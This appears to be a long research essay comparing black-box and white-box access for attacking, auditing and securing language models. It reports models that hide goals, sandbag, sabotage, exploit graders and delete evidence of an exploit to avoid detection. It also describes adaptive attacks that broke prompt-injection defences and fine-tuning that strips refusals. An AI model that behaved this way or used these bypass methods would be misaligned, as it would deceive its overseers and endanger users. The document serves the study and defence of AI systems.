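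In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. All nine were claimed to be secure against white-box attackers, but seven depended on hiding the gradient. Some used steps like the rounding filter. Others changed the input at random, so that each calculation gave a different gradient, or passed it through so many stages that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

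Each way of hiding the gradient had a fairly simple workaround. If a defence uses a filter that leaves the picture almost unchanged, the attacker runs the filter normally but calculates the gradient as if it weren't there. If the defence makes random changes, the attacker averages the gradient over many of them. These attacks completely broke six of the seven defences that hid the gradient, leaving the models right on at most 9% of the pictures, and partly broke the seventh. One of the two defences that didn't hide the gradient trained the model on attacks, and that model still got 47% of the pictures right.

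The study also gives defenders a warning sign. Anyone with white-box access can run every black-box attack too, so the best white-box attack should do at least as well as the best black-box one. If it does worse, something is probably wrong with the white-box attack, and a hidden gradient is a likely cause. The researchers listed five such signs and cautioned that they might not catch every case. Other researchers began to treat the list as a complete test anyway, so Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) repeated the warning in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

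Hidden gradients are a form of security by obscurity, and they can mislead the defender as well as the attacker. To test a defence, the defender needs an attack as strong as any she expects to face. Failed attacks can't prove that the defence works, however many there are, while a single successful one shows that it doesn't.

Defenders need gradients to build defences as well as to test them. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training a network on digits altered with the gradient cut its error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on digits altered at random by the same amount still had error rates of 86% and 90%. Djilani and colleagues found that models trained to withstand white-box attacks generally withstood black-box attacks better too. One exception combined a robust model with an ordinary one, and transfer attacks exploited the ordinary model.

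### Twelve defences that failed

Language models brought two new kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to give harmful help that its safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI agent that reads it for its user follows them. Researchers have published many defences against both, often reporting attack success rates near zero.

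Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested 12 of these defences. They argued that the published tests mostly reused old attacks already known to the defences' designers, and so were too weak. A real attacker sees the defence first and adapts to it. They therefore used four kinds of adaptive attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning (which trains a language model to write better attacks), automated search, and a contest with more than 500 human participants.

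| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% each |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check that the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 95% |
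| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

With fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign. The researchers warn against ranking the defences by these figures because the tests differed.

Tests of the MELON defence give a rare measurement of how much knowing a defence's design helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different, secret task, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this design. With the paper and the implementation details, it succeeded 95% of the time, so secrecy had protected MELON only a little.

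Most of these results came from methods that did not use the target's gradient. The researchers call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and recommend working on the text directly. The results support the case for strong testing more than they support premise 1, since the attackers broke nearly everything without the weights.

Other studies also find that fixed attacks make a defence look stronger than it is, though the size of the effect varies. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that eight earlier defences against prompt injection had all failed more than half the time under adaptive attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap, with the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeding 21.7% of the time on average and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection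 Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

A filter like that suits secrets that a developer can specify exactly. Newer defences use separate programs to check an agent's actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether these defences can withstand an attacker who knows their rules.

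In *RAISED* (2026), an automated attack on a new defence made no progress in most of its runs. Every attempt in those runs scored zero, so the attack had nothing to improve on, a problem similar to the rounding filter's zero gradient. The researchers did not count the failed attack as evidence that their defence was robust.

### Stronger attackers in 2026

By late 2026, leading models resisted most older attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind team, reports that attacks from a large public contest for human testers now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The team built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes and can together try up to 320 attacks on the target. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to get the target to take a harmless action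 unrelated to the user's request.

The team tested seven models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust and resisted attacks in 66% of the scenarios. The other six resisted in 10% or fewer, and four in just 1%. These figures probably overstate the danger to users, because a model that takes a harmless action might still refuse a harmful one. The researchers also switched off the defences that Google places around its Gemini models.

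*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained specifically to find attacks. It learned by playing against a group of defending models while they learned to resist it. In scenarios from the public contest, it found more successful attacks than the human testers had. As in Goodfellow's experiment, strong attacks were then used to train the defence, in this case GPT-5.6. OpenAI calls GPT-5.6 its most robust model so far against prompt injection.

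GPT-Red has mostly black-box access. It sends an attack and observes what the target does. Often it also sees the probability the target assigned to each word of its answer, which makes the access grey-box. Only someone who can change the target's weights can use successful attacks to make it more robust, and for a closed model that is the developer.

### Weak tools or a weak premise?

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against premise 1. It reports attacks on AI agents in 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Against Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights, the gradient-based method GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time. TAP, a black-box method in which one language model writes attacks and another scores them, succeeded 45.2% of the time.

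Athalye's reasoning applies here too. An attacker with the weights can still run TAP, so having the weights can't lower her chance of success. The result shows that GCG works less well than TAP for this task, but it doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by using both. The two methods may find different failures, just as Finifter's review and Burp Suite found different flaws in the same programs.

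TAP also used GPT-5, a far more capable model than the target, to write its attacks, while GCG had only the gradient of a small model and limited computing time. Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's poor results to its unstable search under that limit. As in the older experiments on software, the attacks differed in technique as well as access.

Human testers' successes are just as hard to interpret. On a selection of scenarios in the 2025 study, people succeeded every time and automated search succeeded 69% of the time. But this compares a large group's combined efforts with one search program, which didn't use gradients either.

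There is good evidence that white-box tools have been weak. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a library of more than 30 existing white-box attacks and let them write and test improved versions. Against an OpenAI model with public weights that screens messages for dangerous content, the best existing attack succeeded 47.5% of the time and the best new one 80%, using the same amount of computing. Against a 70-billion-weight version of MetaSecAlign, a new attack raised the success rate from 82% to 100%, even though the agents had developed it on unrelated models.

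Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known methods, and few ideas were completely new. If an AI agent can gain that much from existing methods, earlier failures of gradient attacks are weak evidence of the gradient's limits. The 100% isn't directly comparable with the 96% that Nasr's black-box search achieved against MetaSecAlign, because the tasks were different. Black-box methods already worked so well there that the gradient could add little.

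Better tools won't remove all of this limit, however, because they can't create words in between the existing ones. The factor of √n from the linear example therefore doesn't carry over to text. A capable language model has also learned a lot about what persuades other models, and it can use that knowledge without access to the target's weights.

Kurakin and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of access on attacks. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide this reasoning from users. The team kept the attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and the limit of 150 attempts the same, and changed only whether the attacker could read the target's reasoning.

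| Target | Attack success, reasoning hidden | Attack success, reasoning visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 8% |

The extra access helped every time, although a difference of two scenarios in a hundred could easily be chance. The rough calculation that gave a λ of 2.8 for source code gives 1.1 to 1.6 for the first three models. It gives no figure for Argon because the attacker without access never succeeded against it.

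Using a better attacker raised the success rate more than this access did. With the reasoning still hidden, Gemini 4 Argon had a 66% success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 27% for the weaker attacker. Against Argon itself, Argon's success rate was 13%, compared with zero for the weaker attacker. Hiding a model's internals is therefore likely to protect it less as attackers get better models.

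Reasoning text is only a small part of a model's internals, and a similar test with gradients would be more informative. It would give a strong language-model attacker the target's gradient in half the runs and withhold it in the rest. Hofer and colleagues' results suggest that the gradient matters less when an attacker can query the target freely. But the attacks they developed on small public models didn't transfer to GPT-5, so an attacker who can't query the target has no easy substitute for its weights.

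## How far access to internals helps people understand a model

An attacker can stop once a model gives the output she wanted, but an auditor, who judges whether the model is safe to use, has to predict how it will behave in conversations nobody has tried. To do that, she needs some idea of why it behaves as it does, and Casper and colleagues argue that she can't get this from inputs and outputs alone. Researchers have since tested the claim by planting secrets in models and comparing which methods uncover them. Black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs, have often worked as well as or better than white-box methods, which also use the model's internals.

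### The case against black-box audits

An auditor's failure to find a problem doesn't prove that there is none, just as failed attacks don't prove that a defence is secure. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 100,000 conversations. An auditor who tries 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, but in a service that handles ten million conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times daily. This calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. Casper and colleagues warn that black-box results depend heavily on which inputs the auditor thinks to try, and that a developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

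Failures are also hard to explain from outside because the auditor can't examine a model's components separately. She can ask the model for its reasons, but Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models' explanations tended not to match how they had reached their answers. For example, a model might say it rejected a loan application because of low income when the applicant's name had made the difference.

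In 2021, while lobbying over the European Union's draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as examining its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim was about source code, but several later experiments on model internals point to a similar conclusion.

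Casper and colleagues illustrate their case with an auditor who suspects that a model flatters users by telling conservatives and liberals what each group wants to hear. With black-box access, she can write pairs of conversations that differ only in the user's politics and compare the answers. Matching answers would be little evidence about other conversations. With access to the activations, she can train a classifier on them to predict whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't flatter people in this way, because it can't adjust its answers to a user's politics if its activations don't encode them.

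The logic is sound, but the test will rarely give such a reassuring result. When a user writes "I'm a conservative", a capable model's activations will almost certainly encode that fact, since it may be useful for answering a later question. The classifier will then succeed whether or not the model flatters the user, so the auditor will still have to compare answers. A failed classifier isn't conclusive either, because a better one might have found the information.

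### What probes, sparse autoencoders and steering can establish

A probe is a classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one, the auditor collects two kinds of conversations, runs the model on them and records its activations at a chosen point in the calculation. A training program then finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted total is high for one kind of conversation and low for the other. The arithmetic is the same as in the cat-and-dog model, with activations in place of brightness. The auditor then tests the probe on conversations she left out of its training.

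If the probe passes, the activations contain information that separates the two kinds of conversation. The model may not use that information, and the probe may not be detecting the difference the auditor intended. If the liberal users in her examples happened to write longer messages, the probe may be detecting message length.

A probe also detects only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder can help an auditor find other things to look for. It is a separate network that learns to represent each set of activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features, chosen from a very large set, and to rebuild the original activations from them. A person or a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label, such as "regulatory frameworks". The auditor can then run the model on a new conversation and read the labels of the active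 features.

Such a list can be long, and much of it is uninformative. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, ranked features by a simple score:

score = average activation × log(1 / share of all text on which the feature is active).

A feature with an average activation of 5 that is active on half of all text scores about 3.5, using natural logarithms. A feature with an average activation of 2 that is active on one word in 10,000 scores about 18, so the auditor sees it first. It is still only a lead, because its label is somebody's guess and the feature may have no effect on the answer even when it is active.

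Steering directly tests whether changing a model's activations changes its answers. The auditor records the activations for contrasting pairs of texts, such as honest and dishonest answers, and calculates the average difference. She adds that difference to the activations while the model answers a new question, then compares the result with its normal answer. Because she made the change herself, she can learn about causes, but her evidence comes from an altered model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found in *AuditBench* that models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have.

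Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder uses two language models. One turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that an auditor can read these descriptions directly, without first working out from examples what each feature means. But the autoencoder's training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild and doesn't explicitly reward true ones.

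### Auditors who know there may be a secret

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden property and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes an influential game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. Their model had a concealed goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams discovered the goal.

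Anthropic later gave the same game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools (tools for studying a model's internals). *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and that running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training data search were both essential to winning, which supports the view that auditors need more than black-box access. But training data is outside-the-box information, so an auditor with only the weights would have lacked one of the two essential tools.

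Cywiński and colleagues compared the methods more directly. They trained three kinds of model, each to keep a different secret: a particular word, an instruction that reached the model in code, or the user's gender. A smaller language model, the auditor, had to guess the secret. When the auditor read an ordinary conversation, information from the activations usually improved its guesses. The same kind of information from a model without the secret generally didn't help.

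When the conversation was instead a direct attempt to make the model confess, black-box methods worked best. In one, the auditor writes the opening of the model's own answer, such as "My secret is", and lets the model continue. In another, the model writes the user's next message, because training to keep a secret as the assistant may not carry over to the user's part. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender, but almost no method worked well for the secret word. White-box methods helped less, possibly because a model may not need its secret to refuse an answer, in which case the activations would not reveal it.

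Ordinary customers may not be able to use these black-box methods, because some services don't let them write the model's half of a conversation. But an auditor can ask for permission to do so without asking for the weights.

AISI, which also tested Mythos Preview, studied sandbagging, a harder secret to uncover. A model sandbags when it performs worse on a test than it can. If it did so on tests of dangerous abilities, it could mislead the people deciding whether to release it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave three or four auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging. In the first phase, the auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. In the second, they could also fine-tune the models.

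Anthropic ran a game with an easier target, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three models to sabotage work at the company, but did not train them to escape detection, and mixed them with two harmless models. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and one experienced researcher reviewed its reports and some of the transcripts.

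| Game | Methods | Models classified correctly | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, first phase | Transcripts, prompts, probes | 1 of 5 | 160 person-hours |
| AISI, second phase | Fine-tuning added | 2 of 5 | 80 person-hours |
| Anthropic saboteurs | Test conversations only | 5 of 5 | 2 hours |

In the first phase, AISI's auditors classified only one of the five models correctly, whereas tossing a coin for each would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, mainly because they relied too much on transcripts and prompts. The probes were more useful and correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but they also responded to harmless habits, such as frequent double negatives.

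Fine-tuning worked best, and a single correct example of the task was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a sudden improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers fine-tune models to remove possible sandbagging even when they can't tell whether it is present.

The two games differed mostly in how well the models hid what they were doing. A careful reader could find evidence of overt sabotage in the models' conversations, sometimes in written reasoning that stated the intention outright. AISI's models came from a team trying to defeat the auditors. Each game had only one small group of auditors, so neither result gives a reliable success rate.

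### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench makes the comparison on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models, with four versions per behaviour, and trained the models to deny it. The behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with every set of tools.

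| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing a given opening, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
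| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools overall were all black-box. The five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. But on models trained more strongly not to confess, the investigator's success was nearly four percentage points lower with those tools than with chat alone.

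Extra tools could do harm because the investigator had limited time and attention, and noisy output drew it towards false leads. It also missed good leads. In one case, a sparse autoencoder showed that features for the format of competitive programming problems were active in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Which tools helped depended on the behaviour the model was hiding, as two cases show. With chat alone, the investigator identified one set of models' bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 and an activation oracle to 14, but two of the black-box tools reached 15. For models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped. Having the model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the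 invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

As in the software experiments, the tools differed in technique as well as access. The successful black-box tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts. Without that help, the same three tools did no better than plain chat. Most of the white-box tools examined activations from the same 50 generic prompts every time. Better-chosen prompts might have improved their results, so AuditBench is stronger evidence about today's tools than about what people could learn from the weights.

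Planted secrets may also make white-box tools look better than they are, because fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave obvious traces in the activations. In an early draft of their work, Cywiński and colleagues found that white-box methods were very effective at revealing the secret word, but this was partly an accident of the training data. Most of the advantage disappeared after they mixed in unrelated conversations. A flaw that develops gradually in ordinary training may leave fainter traces, which makes it more significant that black-box methods did better even on planted secrets.

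### Having the weights is not understanding them

Someone who has all of a model's weights can calculate exactly what it will answer and still not know why. The tools are meant to explain the model's answers. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether three of them can explain behaviour that nobody had planted.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B model explained a short animation program and, in 26 of 30 answers, gave the wrong range for a function that picks random numbers. When an AI investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The investigator needed only black-box access to find that the names had caused the mistake, because all it did was edit prompts and collect repeated answers.

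Karvonen and colleagues then showed another AI the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. This held for two audited models and for predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and an overnight attempt by an AI agent to find better settings didn't help.

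The tools' output usually mentioned both the concept in the edit and the behaviour it affected, but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other. The natural language autoencoder did so for 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The experiment excluded steering, because an auditor who can change the model's activations could come close to running the real test instead of predicting its result. The results are therefore evidence against reading activations as a way to find causes, but they don't show whether intervention would work.

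*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers an explanation for why similar tools helped in games with planted secrets. By its definitions, someone reading activations can do better than someone reading the transcript only when the activations contain information that the input doesn't, such as a secret from fine-tuning. It also cites work by Chalnev in which written descriptions could be matched to the right set of activations among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple probes were still better at classifying the same activations. A description can apparently identify a set of activations without being very informative about it.

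*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that auditors already use these tools before models are released. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's researchers found cases where the model appeared to be reasoning about how it would be graded, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading. An early version of Mythos Preview wrote an exploit and then removed the evidence, and the autoencoder described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. A transcript would have shown the deletion but might not have shown its purpose.

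Bazzani and Mossing also tested the tool on knowledge that a model has but can't state. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period, or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself.

That is a clear success for white-box access, but Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B just from reading the text. An auditor studying a small model may therefore be able to have a more capable model read the text instead of looking inside. No better reader exists for the most capable model, so internals may matter most there.

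The descriptions often contain false statements. A short final stage of training, in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, made them much more accurate. Drawing on more of the model's layers and on earlier parts of the text helped with other tasks. But none of these changes made the tool better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Long training also made it worse at some tasks even as it kept improving at rebuilding activations. So far, the tools have made more progress in showing what information a model holds than in explaining its behaviour.

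### What these methods cost, and who can use them

The evidence here supports Premise 2 well. A probe or a steering experiment needs little computing power beyond running the model, but choosing the examples and telling a real signal from a false alarm take judgement. AISI's auditors had prepared their methods in advance and still found their probe results hard to interpret and trust. They spent up to 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 per model.

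Sparse autoencoders and the tools that write descriptions have to be trained before use. Cywiński and colleagues built their secret-keeping models from models that already had published sparse autoencoders. Bazzani and Mossing trained both halves of their natural language autoencoder from copies of Qwen3-8B, through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Doing the same for a leading commercial model would take far more computing power, which its developer is likely to have but an outside auditor probably doesn't.

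Using the finished tool to describe the activations at every word of a long transcript also takes too much computation, so Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging them over stretches of up to 256 words or word parts. With the longest stretches, a transcript of 25,600 words or word parts would need 100 descriptions instead of 25,600. The averaging hid clues that appeared at a single point, such as a secret word, but it made invented facts easier to detect as long as the stretch was no longer than the invented text.

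By comparison, one of the black-box investigations by Karvonen and colleagues cost $1 to $2 in model fees, and a cheaper investigator could do it for less than a tenth of that. An auditor with a small budget would do better to spend it on black-box investigations first.

AI auditors can supply part of the missing skill. Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough expert human auditors for statistically meaningful tests, but it can run as many copies of an agent as it can pay for. Its agents have already helped audit Claude models before release. One agent writes tests for a given behaviour, and 88% of the time its tests distinguished models with that behaviour from models without it.

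The agents are weak at judgement. The agent in the hidden-goal game tended to fixate on its early ideas. A group of many agents won only 42% of its games, although just four independent attempts by one agent would include at least one correct answer about 43% of the time. The group was therefore probably overlooking correct answers or repeating the same mistakes. In the sabotage game, the AI auditor's own report exposed one of three saboteurs. The auditor had flagged incriminating conversations for the other two, but these got lost in a summary of thousands of conversations, and the human researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

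Haiku 4.5 is also a fairly small model, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the white-box tools' output. But the predictors in Karvonen's experiment were much stronger and still gained nothing. At present, an AI auditor does more to reduce the cost of black-box auditing than to help someone without training understand a model's weights.

### Finding the cause also shows where to change it

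A developer who knows which part of a model produces a harmful behaviour can repair that part, whereas a black-box auditor can mostly just suggest more training on the examples that went wrong. Casper and colleagues consider this one of the main benefits of white-box access. The same knowledge can also help attackers, because someone who can locate a safeguard inside a model knows where to interfere with it. Casper and colleagues cite cases in which interpretability tools helped researchers discover new kinds of attack.

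Attackers may benefit from access to internals before auditors do, because an attacker only needs a change that works and can check it by looking at the output, while an auditor needs a true explanation of the model's behavior and has no simple way to check one. For example, steering that produces false confessions misleads an auditor, but it would count as a success for someone who only wants the model to behave differently.

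But only someone who can change the model's weights or activations can use such a finding directly. If an auditor reports which part of a closed model is at fault, the developer can act on it immediately, while outsiders can do little with it unless they have the weights of a model that works similarly.

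## Why releasing model weights differs from publishing source code

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can change the model as well as study it. People can change published source code too, but altering your own copy of a program doesn't usually help you break into anyone else's, whereas an altered copy of a model may be all an attacker needs. This is the main reason to doubt premise 4, the claim that what holds for source code holds for model weights.

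### Three conditions that favour defenders of software

Publishing a program's code helps its defenders if the developer can fix the flaws readers find, the fixes reach the copies people use, and an attacker has to break into somebody else's copy.

Developers can fix some flaws in a model by retraining it, but getting the fix to users is harder. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. If someone found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish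 a better version but couldn't recall the old one.

Many users of an open-weight model would gladly switch to a better version. For example, a hospital that uses one to summarise email wants it to ignore instructions that an attacker hides in a message, so the hospital has the same reason to update the model as to patch a server. But if it uses a version that another company adapted from the original weights, it may have to wait for that company to update it. Casper and colleagues note that open models often go through many stages of modification, sometimes in different countries.

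Someone who wants harmful help from a model will keep an old version if it gives her that help. The model runs on her own computer, so she doesn't need to break into anything. She can switch off any filters that came with it, and the developer can't see what she asks.

| Condition | Open-source program on a server | Open-weight model, attacked through its user's email | Open-weight model, misused by the person who downloaded it |
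|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer fix the flaw? | Usually | Partly, by retraining | Partly, by retraining |
| Does the fix reach the copy that matters? | If the owner installs it | If the owner downloads the new version | No |
| Does the attacker have to get past a defender? | Yes | Yes | Not to use the model |

So premise 4 holds fairly well when an outsider attacks someone who is using the model honestly. It fails for misuse, which most of the dispute over open weights is about. In Anderson's theorem, attacks get harder over time because programmers remove the flaws that testers find. Those fixes don't reach a copy that its user never updates, so misusing it gets no harder after she downloads it.

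### How easily fine-tuning removes safeguards

A model learns to refuse requests through training, and more training can undo this. Researchers had shown this by 2023, and had also found that fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose could accidentally weaken its safeguards. Attempts to make safeguards more durable had little success. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo earlier methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often within a few dozen. Each step adjusts the weights slightly after a batch of examples.

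Outside the laboratory, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues, who also report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Closed models have a related weakness when their developers offer fine-tuning as a service, but those developers can monitor the service and cut off customers.

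Altering a model costs far less than making one. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of processor time, worth about $6 million at early 2024 prices. The fine-tuning attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran on a smaller model each took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost $340 even at $10 per processor-hour.

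### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Training a model to refuse leaves most of its knowledge intact, so a little more training can bring the dangerous answers back. O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from acquiring the knowledge at all. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons.

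Their filter has two stages. A program looks for technical terms such as "pathogen" and approves any document with fewer than two of them. A small language model then classifies the remaining documents as ones to keep or remove. Because over 90% of documents never reached the language model, filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document that the first stage didn't approve, about 8% of the text in the main phase of training.

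The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge but no better than chance on one form of the biology test. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million words or word parts of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts the activations produced by dangerous text.

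The filtered models could still answer a question about knowledge they lacked when the researchers included a relevant scientific abstract with it. Circuit breaking prevented this, so combining it with filtering helps, but no combination held against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. The researchers point out that the model may not help such an attacker much, since someone who can find the documents could also read them. They tested small models on multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones, so the results may not apply to a leading model doing practical work.

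OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. OpenAI cut several biology training datasets roughly in half, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI hadn't cut this way. Removing half the material on a subject may achieve little if the remaining half covers most of the same facts. Casper and colleagues conclude that results may depend on the details of the filter, which developers rarely publish.

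Casper and colleagues find that filtering training data works best when it removes a whole area of science or engineering. It works poorly for habits such as toxic language and for narrower scientific topics. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. For example, a model that doesn't know enough to find a flaw in a program can't help someone fix it. Casper and colleagues also expect that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it difficult.

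### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are little help in judging a copy whose owner has trained the refusals away, so before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as an attacker could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an expert attacker with good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

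Further training cut the refusal rate to nearly 0% without reducing the model's general ability. On one set of questions about biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the human expert baseline. The researchers then trained separate copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

| Altered gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
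|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before alteration | Much better on many tests, partly because it no longer refused | Slightly better on the hardest contest problems, within the margin of error |
| o3, a closed OpenAI model | One point better on one test and worse on OpenAI's others; about equal on an outside group's tests | Worse on every test |
| Other open-weight models | Generally the best, by a small margin | Not compared |

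OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reached the same conclusion about the altered gpt-oss in both fields. OpenAI then released the weights.

The study used a much more realistic standard than counting refusals, but OpenAI was judging its own product and may have missed better ways to raise the model's abilities, which would understate the risk. The researchers also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with those and overstated gpt-oss's contribution.

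Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would solve 75% of the hardest contest problems given 367 attempts at each. They thought a well-funded attacker could afford that many while searching open-source code on her own machines, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. This fits Swire's point that secrecy protects a system better when its owner can see failed attempts.

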